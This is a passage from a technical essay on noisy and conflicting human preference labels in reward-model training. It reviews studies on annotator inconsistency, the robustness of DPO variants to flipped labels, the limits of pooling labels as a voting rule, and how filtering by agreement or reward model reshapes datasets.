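Some annotators may disagree with themselves because they had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common. They draw on survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers that people give without having an opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people do form a view, but they base it on whatever the question brings to mind at that moment, which depends on the wording.

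Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two AI training datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. In each dataset, the researchers searched for pairs of items that the same person had scored and whose prompts were close in meaning, as measured with a small language model. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of a person's own variation.

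By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate per annotator was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few careless people.

At least one of the figures in PRISM was probably calculated using a different set of pairs from the others. PRISM gives the average difference over all 683 pairs as 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by an average of about 59 or more. Yet the 44 of them with identical prompts and answers differed by only 35 on average.

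The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points may have been correct. The other three pairs are a better test because both prompts meant the same thing. In those pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

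Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave identical exchanges different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the person constructed on the spot. One annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers chose these cases for being inconsistent, the shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the content of the exchange. If a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference, inconsistent scores for it count as non-attitudes by definition, so the finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is close to circular.

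Neither dataset tests choices between two answers, the kind of label that most preference training uses. Someone may use a 100-point scale inconsistently and still choose reliably between two answers. If a good mood raises her scores for both answers by 30 points, the better answer still scores higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers probably rest on stable preferences. They worry about contested questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or a request is harmful.

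A more basic problem with inferring from unstable labels that an annotator has no preference is that completely stable criteria can also produce very unstable labels when two answers are close in value. Our annotator's weights never change, but under the Bradley-Terry model she picks the correct answer to the leap-year pair only 73% of the time, so she would repeat her choice only 61% of the time. Two judgements of a pair are not enough to distinguish her from someone with no preference. Twenty could be enough, since her choices would settle near 73 to 27 and the other person's near 50–50.

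Labelling at random does little harm in training when a person has no preference. The labels split evenly and train the reward model to score the two answers equally, which is correct for that person. But few people choose at random when they have no view and must answer. In the terms of Xing's model, an annotator who pays no attention to the value of the answers falls back on a default, such as picking whichever comes first or looks longer. A non-attitude then produces a systematic error, so the claim by Ghafouri and colleagues matters even if only a modest share of labels lack a preference behind them.

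In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two averages should be about equal, so the gap suggests a slant. But the scale may produce part of the gap. An annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to disagree with herself, so high scorers will look consistent whether or not they have firmer views. The researchers also found that even annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent, and that age, politics and personality hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers have no simple way to screen for it when they hire.

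### What random flips cost

Imagine that a developer estimates, over many pairs, how strongly our annotator's choices go with correctness. Each label that follows her criteria adds to the pattern and each flipped label subtracts from it. Random flips at rate $e$ therefore shrink the pattern to

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

of its original strength. The chance variation in the estimate stays about the same, and it falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. To see the weaker pattern as clearly as before, the developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

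At a flip rate of 0.16, which corresponds to 73% agreement between two annotators, the factor is 2.2. It is 2.8 at 0.2, the rate that the repeat test suggests, and 6.25 at 0.3. A dataset of 100,000 labels with 30% random flips is then worth about 16,000 clean ones. Collecting more labels can make up for flips at these rates, but the number needed becomes impractical as the rate nears one half. At 0.45, the factor is 100.

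Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar rule for DPO and several related methods. In their setting, prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite responses, and the model's internal representations of each group cluster around a direction. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the flip rate nears one half, and how near depends on the size of the dataset. For looser clusters, the number of pairs needed to withstand a given flip rate $e$ grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the model ranks half of all new pairs wrongly, the same as guessing.

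They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using sets of statements with which a model should learn to agree or disagree. Before training, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of five percentage points, and they averaged the results over ten runs. In one set, about willingness to make a certain kind of trade, the model's representations of the statements to agree with lay far from those of the statements to disagree with, and accuracy held up over a wide range of flip rates. In a second set, about wanting to remove safety precautions, the two groups lay closer together, and accuracy began to decline steadily at a much lower flip rate. A smaller Llama model separated the groups less well and was less robust to flips. A given share of wrong labels therefore does less damage when the model already represents the distinction behind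 the labels clearly.

Each of these tests asks the model to learn a single yes-or-no distinction, which is much easier than recovering several weights. Flip rates in real data may be high. Im and Li cite estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness are noisy. If all of this noise were random flips, the data would be about as informative as clean data a sixth to a quarter of its size.

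Random flips also distort the distance between two answers, though not their order, and extra data cannot undo this. Suppose a faulty interface swaps 20% of our annotator's labels after she has chosen. On a pair with a gap of 1 point, the recorded share for the better answer falls from 73% to 64%, and the Bradley-Terry gap that fits this share is 0.57. On a pair with a gap of 3, the share falls from 95% to 77% and the fitted gap is 1.22. The larger gap was three times the smaller and is now only about twice the smaller. No answer can win more than 80% of the recorded labels, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. A developer could train harder, with a smaller $\beta$, to make up for the smaller scores, but no single value restores both gaps. A reward model fitted without accounting for the flips will rank answers correctly but understate how much the annotator minds a serious fault.

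### Errors that more labels do not remove

Our annotator gives half a point for brevity, so on pairs that differ only in length she should prefer the short answer 62% of the time. Suppose she gets into the habit of treating length as a sign of effort, and this adds a full point to the long answer. The long answer then leads by half a point, so she picks it 62% of the time.

With 100 such labels, the developer's estimate of that share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point, but the estimate has converged on the wrong number, so the reward model now predicts with more confidence that she likes long answers.

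A repeat test would not reveal the problem, because she agrees with herself 53% of the time with or without the habit, since the size of the gap is the same in both cases. A low overall flip rate also offers little protection. If only one pair in twenty differs in length alone, these labels add about three percentage points to the dataset's flip rate. However, the flip rate on those pairs is 62%, and they are the pairs from which the reward model learns about length.

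To find the habit, a developer has to first suspect a feature and then vary it while holding the rest fixed. For example, the developer could swap the order of the two answers or pad one without adding information.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If flips are random and the developer knows their rate, a change to the training loss can cancel their effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed this for DPO in 2024 under the name robust DPO. Let $m$ be the amount by which the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, as DPO measures it against the starting model. Ordinary DPO minimises $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Robust DPO minimises

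$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

The second term is the pair's loss with its label reversed. When $e = 0.3$, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the reversed loss. Suppose A is the better answer, and let $\ell_A$ be the loss when A is labeled better and $\ell_B$ the loss when B is labeled better. In 70% of cases the label is right, and the corrected loss is $1.75\,\ell_A - 0.75\,\ell_B$. In the other 30% it is $1.75\,\ell_B - 0.75\,\ell_A$. The average over all cases is $\ell_A$, because the $\ell_B$ terms cancel. On average, the policy therefore trains as if every label were right, which also removes the distortion of the gaps.

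The correction removes the bias that flipped labels introduce, but it cannot recover the information they destroy. At $e = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined. No other formula would work, because labels that are wrong half the time are no more informative than coin tosses. Just below one half, the formula is defined but of little use. At 0.45 the two multipliers are 5.5 and −4.5, so the loss becomes a small difference between large numbers, and random variation in the dataset overwhelms it.

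A further weakness in practice is that the corrected loss on a single pair has no lower limit, because as $m$ grows the ordinary loss approaches zero while the subtracted term keeps growing. A large model that memorises individual labels can keep reducing this loss indefinitely, even on mislabelled pairs. Conservative DPO, an older and more cautious method, adds the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it. This stops the policy from becoming overconfident about any pair, but it leaves the gaps compressed.

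Both methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset, so they would not help with our annotator's length bias. Most labels are wrong on the pairs that train the policy on length, and training with a correction for an average rate of 0.3 still pushes the policy towards long answers.

### Experiments with deliberate flips

Three papers from 2026 test methods that try to assess each label separately. All three reverse a randomly chosen share of the labels in an existing preference dataset, train a model on the result and use an automatic judge to compare the model's answers with those of another model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins.

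The methods assume that, partway through training, the policy has learned the main pattern in the data, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy is suspect. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each pair three weights, according to how likely it seems that the label is right, reversed or close to a tie. The training loss then mixes an ordinary update, a reversed update and one that discourages any strong preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1. A label at 1 counts in full, a label at 0.5 has no effect, and a label at 0 counts in reverse. The reliability stays at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly reverses a small number of contradicted pairs in each batch and limits the influence of the pairs with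 the largest losses.

| Model and test | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 80 prompts | PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2,000 prompts | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| | Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| | Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| | RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
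| Pythia-2.8B, safety prompts | DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| | Robust DPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| | CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

The entries are win rates in per cent. In both tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the opponent is a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50 means the two models are equally good. The first line comes from Cho and colleagues, who also tried a flip rate of 5% and got 66.9. They ran each setting once, and with 80 prompts the margin of error is about ten points, which is large enough to account for all the variation along that line.

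The next five lines come from Luo and colleagues and are more reliable. They trained on 19,852 comparisons, repeated each setting with three random seeds and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. With ordinary DPO, the win rate fell steadily as the flip rate rose. Robust DPO recovered about 85% of that drop at a flip rate of 10%, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. We would expect something like this because noisy labels carry less information. At a flip rate of 30%, nearly 20,000 labels carry roughly as much as 3,200 clean ones, and a correction that is right on average cannot restore what is missing. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

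PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not decline, and with 30% of the labels reversed they still beat ordinary DPO on clean data. Finding the reversed labels cannot be the main reason for their win rates, because both methods missed most of them. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had reversed, so they could check where each method made its corrections. When 20% of labels were reversed, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on reversed pairs, as it would if placed at random. RW-DPO did better, at 43%, but it flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the untouched ones.

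Both methods also had higher win rates than DPO when no labels had been flipped. This may be because they keep the policy from fitting any label too closely, which helps on all data, or because the automatic judge, itself a reward model, happens to give their answers higher scores. Luo and colleagues mention that both methods slightly lowered the policy's accuracy in ranking clean preference pairs, which means it agreed less often with the original labels. These results are therefore good evidence about the quality of answers as the judge scores it, but weak evidence that the policy learned the criteria behind the labels.

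Liu and colleagues used a different task, with about 27,000 pairs from a safety dataset, and a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, so their win rates are comparable only with one another. CompassDPO had the highest win rate at every flip rate. It beat ordinary DPO by 15.7 points with no flips and by 13.3 points at a flip rate of 30%, so again most of its advantage was unrelated to flips. Its lead over the next-best method, Dr. DPO, which trains against a pessimistic view of the noise in the data, was only 2.5 points with no flips and 2.2 points at 30%. Ordinary DPO lost fewer points to the flips than CompassDPO did (2.4 against 4.8), but it had gained less from training. The untrained model scored 40.2, and at a flip rate of 30% ordinary DPO kept only about two-fifths of its improvement over that score, while CompassDPO kept three-quarters. The safety classifiers gave similar results. By one of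 them, unsafe answers rose from 57% to 69% with DPO and from 13% to 22% with CompassDPO.

Trusting the policy over the annotator carries a risk that none of these win rates would show. Suppose the policy has learned that our annotator prefers correct and clear answers but has not yet learned her weaker preference for brevity. When she picks a short answer over a slightly clearer one, the label contradicts the policy and looks like a mistake. The method then reduces the label's weight or reverses it, which removes evidence the policy could have used to learn about brevity. Cho and colleagues recognise that early errors may reinforce themselves, so they delay corrections until the policy has trained for a while. The delay helps with criteria that the policy learns late, but does little for a criterion that shows in only a few labels.

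Having only one label per pair also limits how accurately any method can detect reversed labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knew the annotator's exact scores would misjudge whether it was reversed with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two answers' scores and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. This probability is 27% for the leap-year pair, which has a gap of 1, and below 1% for a gap of 5, so reversals are much easier to detect when the gap is large.

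### Artificial flips and human mistakes

Random reversal flips every pair's label with the same probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make more mistakes on close pairs, and the repeat test weakly suggests the same. Our annotator goes against her criteria on 38% of pairs with a gap of half a point but only 5% of those with a gap of 3. A wrong label on a close pair does little harm, because the two answers are worth nearly the same. Reversing 30% of all labels at random also reverses about 30% of the obvious ones, which trains the model in thousands of cases to prefer a terrible answer to a good one. In this respect artificial flips are more harmful than human mistakes, though also easier to detect. In a simulation where all the flips fell on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the correct labels.

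Im and Li also tested a more realistic version, in which labels were more likely to be flipped when the gap between the two responses was smaller. Accuracy changed in much the same way as with uniform flips, so the distribution of random errors may not greatly affect how much data a developer needs.

Another difference is that Cho and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both started with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from an AI system's scores. The original labels contain whatever biases that system has, so "0% flipped" means only that the experimenters reversed none of them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs they left unchanged may include natural errors and effects of length or style.

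The most important limitation of the language-model experiments is that they flip labels at random, whereas people's mistakes are often systematic. Only a simulation by Luo and colleagues addresses this. They gave an artificial annotator a known set of weights and reversed between 10% and 40% of its labels. The reversals were random in one version. In the other, they depended on a feature that played no part in the annotator's true preferences, much as a person might habitually pick longer answers. The researchers then measured the angle between the true weights and those each method recovered. A smaller angle means that the recovered weights are closer to the correct proportions.

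When labels were flipped at random, ordinary DPO and robust DPO both ended at an angle of 0.38. Robust DPO's correction reduced the overall error in the weights by about a third because it restored their size without changing their proportions. When the flips depended on a feature, all seven methods compared, including robust DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, ended between 0.57 and 0.59. Training on the correct labels gave an angle of 0.15.

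## Disagreement between annotators, pooling and filtering

Two annotators can apply their own criteria perfectly and still choose different answers. Our annotator gives 2 points for correctness and 1 for clarity, and her colleague does the reverse. If neither made mistakes, she would always pick the correct but unclear answer to the leap-year question, and he would always pick the clear but wrong one. Neither label would be a flip, because each follows its annotator's criteria. But a developer who pooled their labels would see a 50–50 split, as they would expect if both annotators chose at random.

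Agreement rates do not distinguish differences in annotators' standards from errors. Suppose annotators make no mistakes, but half the pairs in a dataset depend on a criterion that 95% of them share, such as correctness, and the other half on one that only 60% share, such as a preference for short answers. Two annotators picked at random agree on 90.5% of the first half ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$) and 52% of the second ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), or about 71% overall. The formula that converts agreement into a flip rate assumes a single standard, so it would give 17% here, although the true flip rate is zero.

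### Agreement rates since 2022

Real agreement rates are often close to 71%. In OpenAI's paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that the annotators who supplied training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the same year, Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators they had hired only about 63% of the time. The lower figure measures agreement between two groups rather than within one, and the annotators had mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

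Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, also compared two groups. In-house annotators with several rounds of training and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

When the researchers counted only pairs with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% were presumably pairs that one group still called a tie. Where both groups named a winner, they agreed on about 92% of pairs. The agreement rate is therefore 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how ties are treated, and most of the apparent disagreement was about whether either answer was better.

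Many newer papers report agreement as a chance-corrected coefficient, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 0.70 for a small group of PhD students who judged each item by a written criterion supplied with it. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on testing the automatic judges that evaluate AI agents, had three people compare each of 150 pairs and say how sure they were. Agreement was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.27 on the other 109. Agreement seems to be higher when questions are narrow and annotators are confident, though the tasks and the people differed too much to compare the papers directly.

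### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only combined judgements had been public. Four people compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five scored each answer in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

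They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the model is unable to help | 4% | 4% |
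| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. In another pair, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described such a server and the other began acting as one, both reasonable readings of the request.

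Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, with more than 75% influenced by things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The samples were small, and the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (coefficients of 0.58 and 0.59). But errors would have to be more than twice as common as the researchers found in HelpSteer2, and more than three times as common in MultiPref, to play a part in most of the disagreements.

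Annotators may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can answer consistently, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the problem. If the three share values and only read the word differently, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. If they want different things from a chatbot, clearer instructions would only make them all judge by the developer's standard.

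### What a pooled score erases

Pooling means training one reward model on the labels of several people. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one, on pairs that differ only in length. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this split by scoring the short answer 0.41 higher. If the initial policy gives short and long answers equally often, the optimal policy gives short answers 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.1 the share is 98%, and at 0.01, which Meta used for some Llama 2 models, it is practically 100%, so the model hardly ever writes the long answers that 40% of annotators prefer.

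The score also doesn't show how many people held each preference. The gap would be 0.41 if every annotator mildly preferred the short answer and picked it 60% of the time, or if 20% always picked it and the other 80% had no preference and chose at random. A developer might reasonably give everyone short answers in either case. But if 40% of users always want the long answer, the developer would have good reason to ask users which they prefer.

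The score also doesn't preserve which annotators held which criterion. If 60% of annotators like short answers and 60% like tables, anywhere from 20% to 60% could like both. When each pair differs in only one feature and the labels are anonymous, the labels would be the same whatever the overlap. The policy learns to write short answers with tables, which might suit as few as 20% of annotators on both features.

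Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models reflect disagreement between annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap on diverging pairs was therefore somewhat smaller than on agreed pairs, but far larger than on ties.

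The researchers also measured how often a strongly disputed pair got a smaller gap than an agreed one, where chance would give 50%. The Bradley-Terry models they trained did so 44% to 49% of the time, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. A reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average score for each answer reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It predicted choices as accurately as the ordinary model, to within a tenth of a percentage point. The labels thus contained some information about disagreement that a single score had discarded, although 62% is still weak detection.

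*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes similar overconfidence in hate-speech classifiers trained on majority labels. The paper only hypothesizes that this extends to reward models, but the gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured are consistent with that hypothesis.

A high acceptance rate explains most of the much larger loss that a study from Malaysia appears to show. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants mark answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three participants. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants, so a method that keeps a single winner would discard an answer that a majority accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgment were an independent draw with that probability of acceptance, about 80% of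 prompts would show the same pattern.

The result is therefore weak evidence on whether Malaysians of different backgrounds accept different answers. The researchers' example supports their point better. People asked when the country became independent may say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Using a single score means ranking one date above the other.

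### Pooled comparisons as an election

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this theory implies for preference-based training. The central result is that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival.

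To see why, take one prompt, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Training settles where the predicted win rate of every answer $y$ against the rivals $z$ matches its real one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so answers with more wins get higher scores, as in Xing's example of three answers. This holds even when no set of scores could reproduce the individual comparisons.

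The Borda count can fail to select an answer that most people rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five people and three colours, and the same votes can illustrate the problem for answer length. Three people prefer the short answer to the long one and two prefer the long one, so the short answer wins. Suppose the model also produces a padded version of the long answer. The two who like length rank the answers long, padded, short, and the other three rank them short, long, padded. Over all comparisons, the long answer wins 7, the short one 6 and the padded one 2, so the long answer now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about long and short. The fitted scores imply that people choose long over short 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%.

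The answers the model happens to write can therefore change which preference wins. This matters because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide what counts as close.

How developers prepare the labels can also change the winner. Many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's choice before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. The short answer then wins again, because it beats each of the others three to two. A reward model whose score must be a weighted sum of fixed features can do worse than either rule. Ge and colleagues proved that, in some cases, such a model is trained to rank one answer above another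 that every annotator prefers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who brought the Borda result to RLHF, use the term hidden context for whatever influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, which here is the annotator's identity. They proposed predicting a spread of scores to make its effect visible. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained that way, it detected disagreement better than chance, but its accuracy on choices fell to between 53% and 57%. Their own version avoided this drop in accuracy by also using ties and the strength of each preference.

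Comparisons also leave out how much each person gains or loses. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the 60% who like short answers value them at 0.6 and long ones at 0.5, while the other 40% value short answers at 0 and long ones at 1. The short answer wins the vote even though its average value is 0.36 and the long answer's is 0.70. A method's distortion is the worst possible ratio of the best average value to the average value the method achieves.

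Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model with consistency $\eta$, which is higher when people pick their preferred answer more reliably. For large $\eta$, ordinary training without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about $\eta$, while no method that takes one comparison from each annotator can guarantee less than about $\eta/2$. Distortion grows with $\eta$ because perfectly reliable choices show which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. These are worst-case bounds, and distortion on ordinary datasets may be much lower.

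Maximal lotteries reach the lower limit. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other assignment would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, each answer gets a probability of one third. Methods known as Nash learning from human feedback train a policy towards a maximal lottery, typically by making it compete with versions of itself.

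But when one answer beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so in the simple 60:40 case the model would always write short answers, despite the 40% who disagree. The method keeps disagreement only when majority preferences form a cycle or there is a tie.

Asking each annotator more than one question also helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how many people hold each set of preferences. This works only if the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

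### The case for compromise

A developer could reply that a model shared by millions of people has to settle their disagreements somehow, and that pooling is a reasonable way. The Borda count favours answers that do fairly well against most rivals. In the five-person example, nobody ranks the winning long answer last, while two of the five rank the short one last. Some would call that a fair compromise. Critics object that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

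The reply is a good defence of choosing one answer when a choice is unavoidable, but many of the disputes in the table above don't require one. A model can ask what an unclear prompt means or let the user set the length, and developers can train several reward models for different groups or adapt one to each user. Personalisation may, however, reinforce what people already believe. To decide between these options, a developer needs to know that people disagree and what they disagree about, which a single pooled score doesn't show.

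Evaluation may also discourage such solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that an automatic judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear prompt, but 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

### Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree

In the earlier dataset, half the pairs depend on a criterion with 95% support and half on one with 60%. If the developer shows each pair to three annotators and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, the chance of keeping a pair is $0.95^3 + 0.05^3$, or 86%, in the first half and $0.6^3 + 0.4^3$, or 28%, in the second. The filter keeps 57% of the data, and the share of contested pairs falls from 50% to about 25%.

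The filter also makes the majority look larger. The short answer wins in $0.216/0.28$, or 77%, of the contested pairs that survive, because three randomly chosen annotators are more likely to all prefer short answers than to all prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry gap for brevity triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would write short answers 77% of the time instead of 60%.

Filtering raises measured accuracy even when the reward model is no better. A reward model that always predicts the majority preference matches 77.5% of individual labels on the unfiltered data and 94% of the verdicts on the filtered data. The score rises only because the test no longer includes the pairs on which the model was bound to fail. Higher accuracy after filtering is therefore evidence of a better reward model only if the test pairs are unfiltered.

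Filters like this are common. *Omni-Reward* removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, after dropping 23% whose written criteria were too vague or too specific. The public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and leaves out those with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored to reach 12,000. Such a filter would mostly remove mistakes if annotators were judging arithmetic answers, but in HelpSteer2 it mostly removes evidence about their tastes, because length and format were the most common causes of disagreement.

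A developer can also filter out disagreement without consulting several annotators. *PADMÉ* used language models as judges to decide which pairs to keep, and the judges tended to discard the pairs on which people split. They did not favor the pairs that people felt surer about, so the filtered set was no easier for people to judge. After two such filters, the annotators' average confidence was still 1.51 on a scale from 0 for a guess to 2 for certain.

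### Filtering by strength of preference

Some developers drop weak preferences instead, as Bai and colleagues did. One argument for this is that weak preferences are less stable, and the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives it some support. But filtering loses information about minor criteria. If our annotator marks every gap below 1 point as "slightly better", the filter removes every pair that differs only in brevity, because brevity is worth only half a point to her. The remaining labels come from pairs where correctness or clarity also differs, and they contain little information about her preference for brevity.

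A confidence filter can also discard most of the data. Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators felt certain would have removed 73% of the pairs in *PADMÉ*.

Annotators can hold strong preferences and still disagree. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Filtering by strength would keep the labels from these pairs, while filtering by agreement would remove them, so the two methods can produce quite different datasets from the same judgements.

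### Filtering with a reward model

Developers can check labels with a reward model using very little compute. They compute the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and drop pairs where it is small or negative. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports this kind of filtering because, in most task categories, a fair share of the labels in public datasets contradict an independent reward model. We can't tell from this finding alone whether the labels or the reward model are wrong.

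*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared its filter's decisions with human judgments. The filter keeps preference labels that match the reward models' rankings and reverses the rest. When it used two reward models together, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When it used a single older model with 8 billion parameters, they agreed with only 69% and 57%, so they would have preferred the original label in more than four out of ten reversals. Whether the filter makes labels more accurate therefore depends largely on the quality of the reward model.

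Even the better filter is risky where people disagree. A reward model trained on the 60:40 split scores the short answer higher, so every label from the 40% contradicts the model. If the filter deletes or reverses those labels, the next reward model learns that everyone prefers short answers. Most people asked to check the reversed labels would approve them, because most people prefer short answers.

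Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that dropping only the pairs with small margins would discard data without removing much disagreement. In those tests, ordinary reward models gave disputed pairs margins about as large as agreed ones.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model to do the opposite. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's labels that contradict a general reward model, because the others reflect tastes that everyone shares. This makes good use of a small dataset, but it also concentrates labeling errors. Suppose the group differs from everyone else on 20% of pairs and 10% of its labels are flipped at random. If the general model is right about everyone else's tastes, the filter keeps the 18% of labels that correctly show a difference and the 8% that are flips on ordinary pairs, so almost a third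 of the training data is wrong.

### Screening annotators

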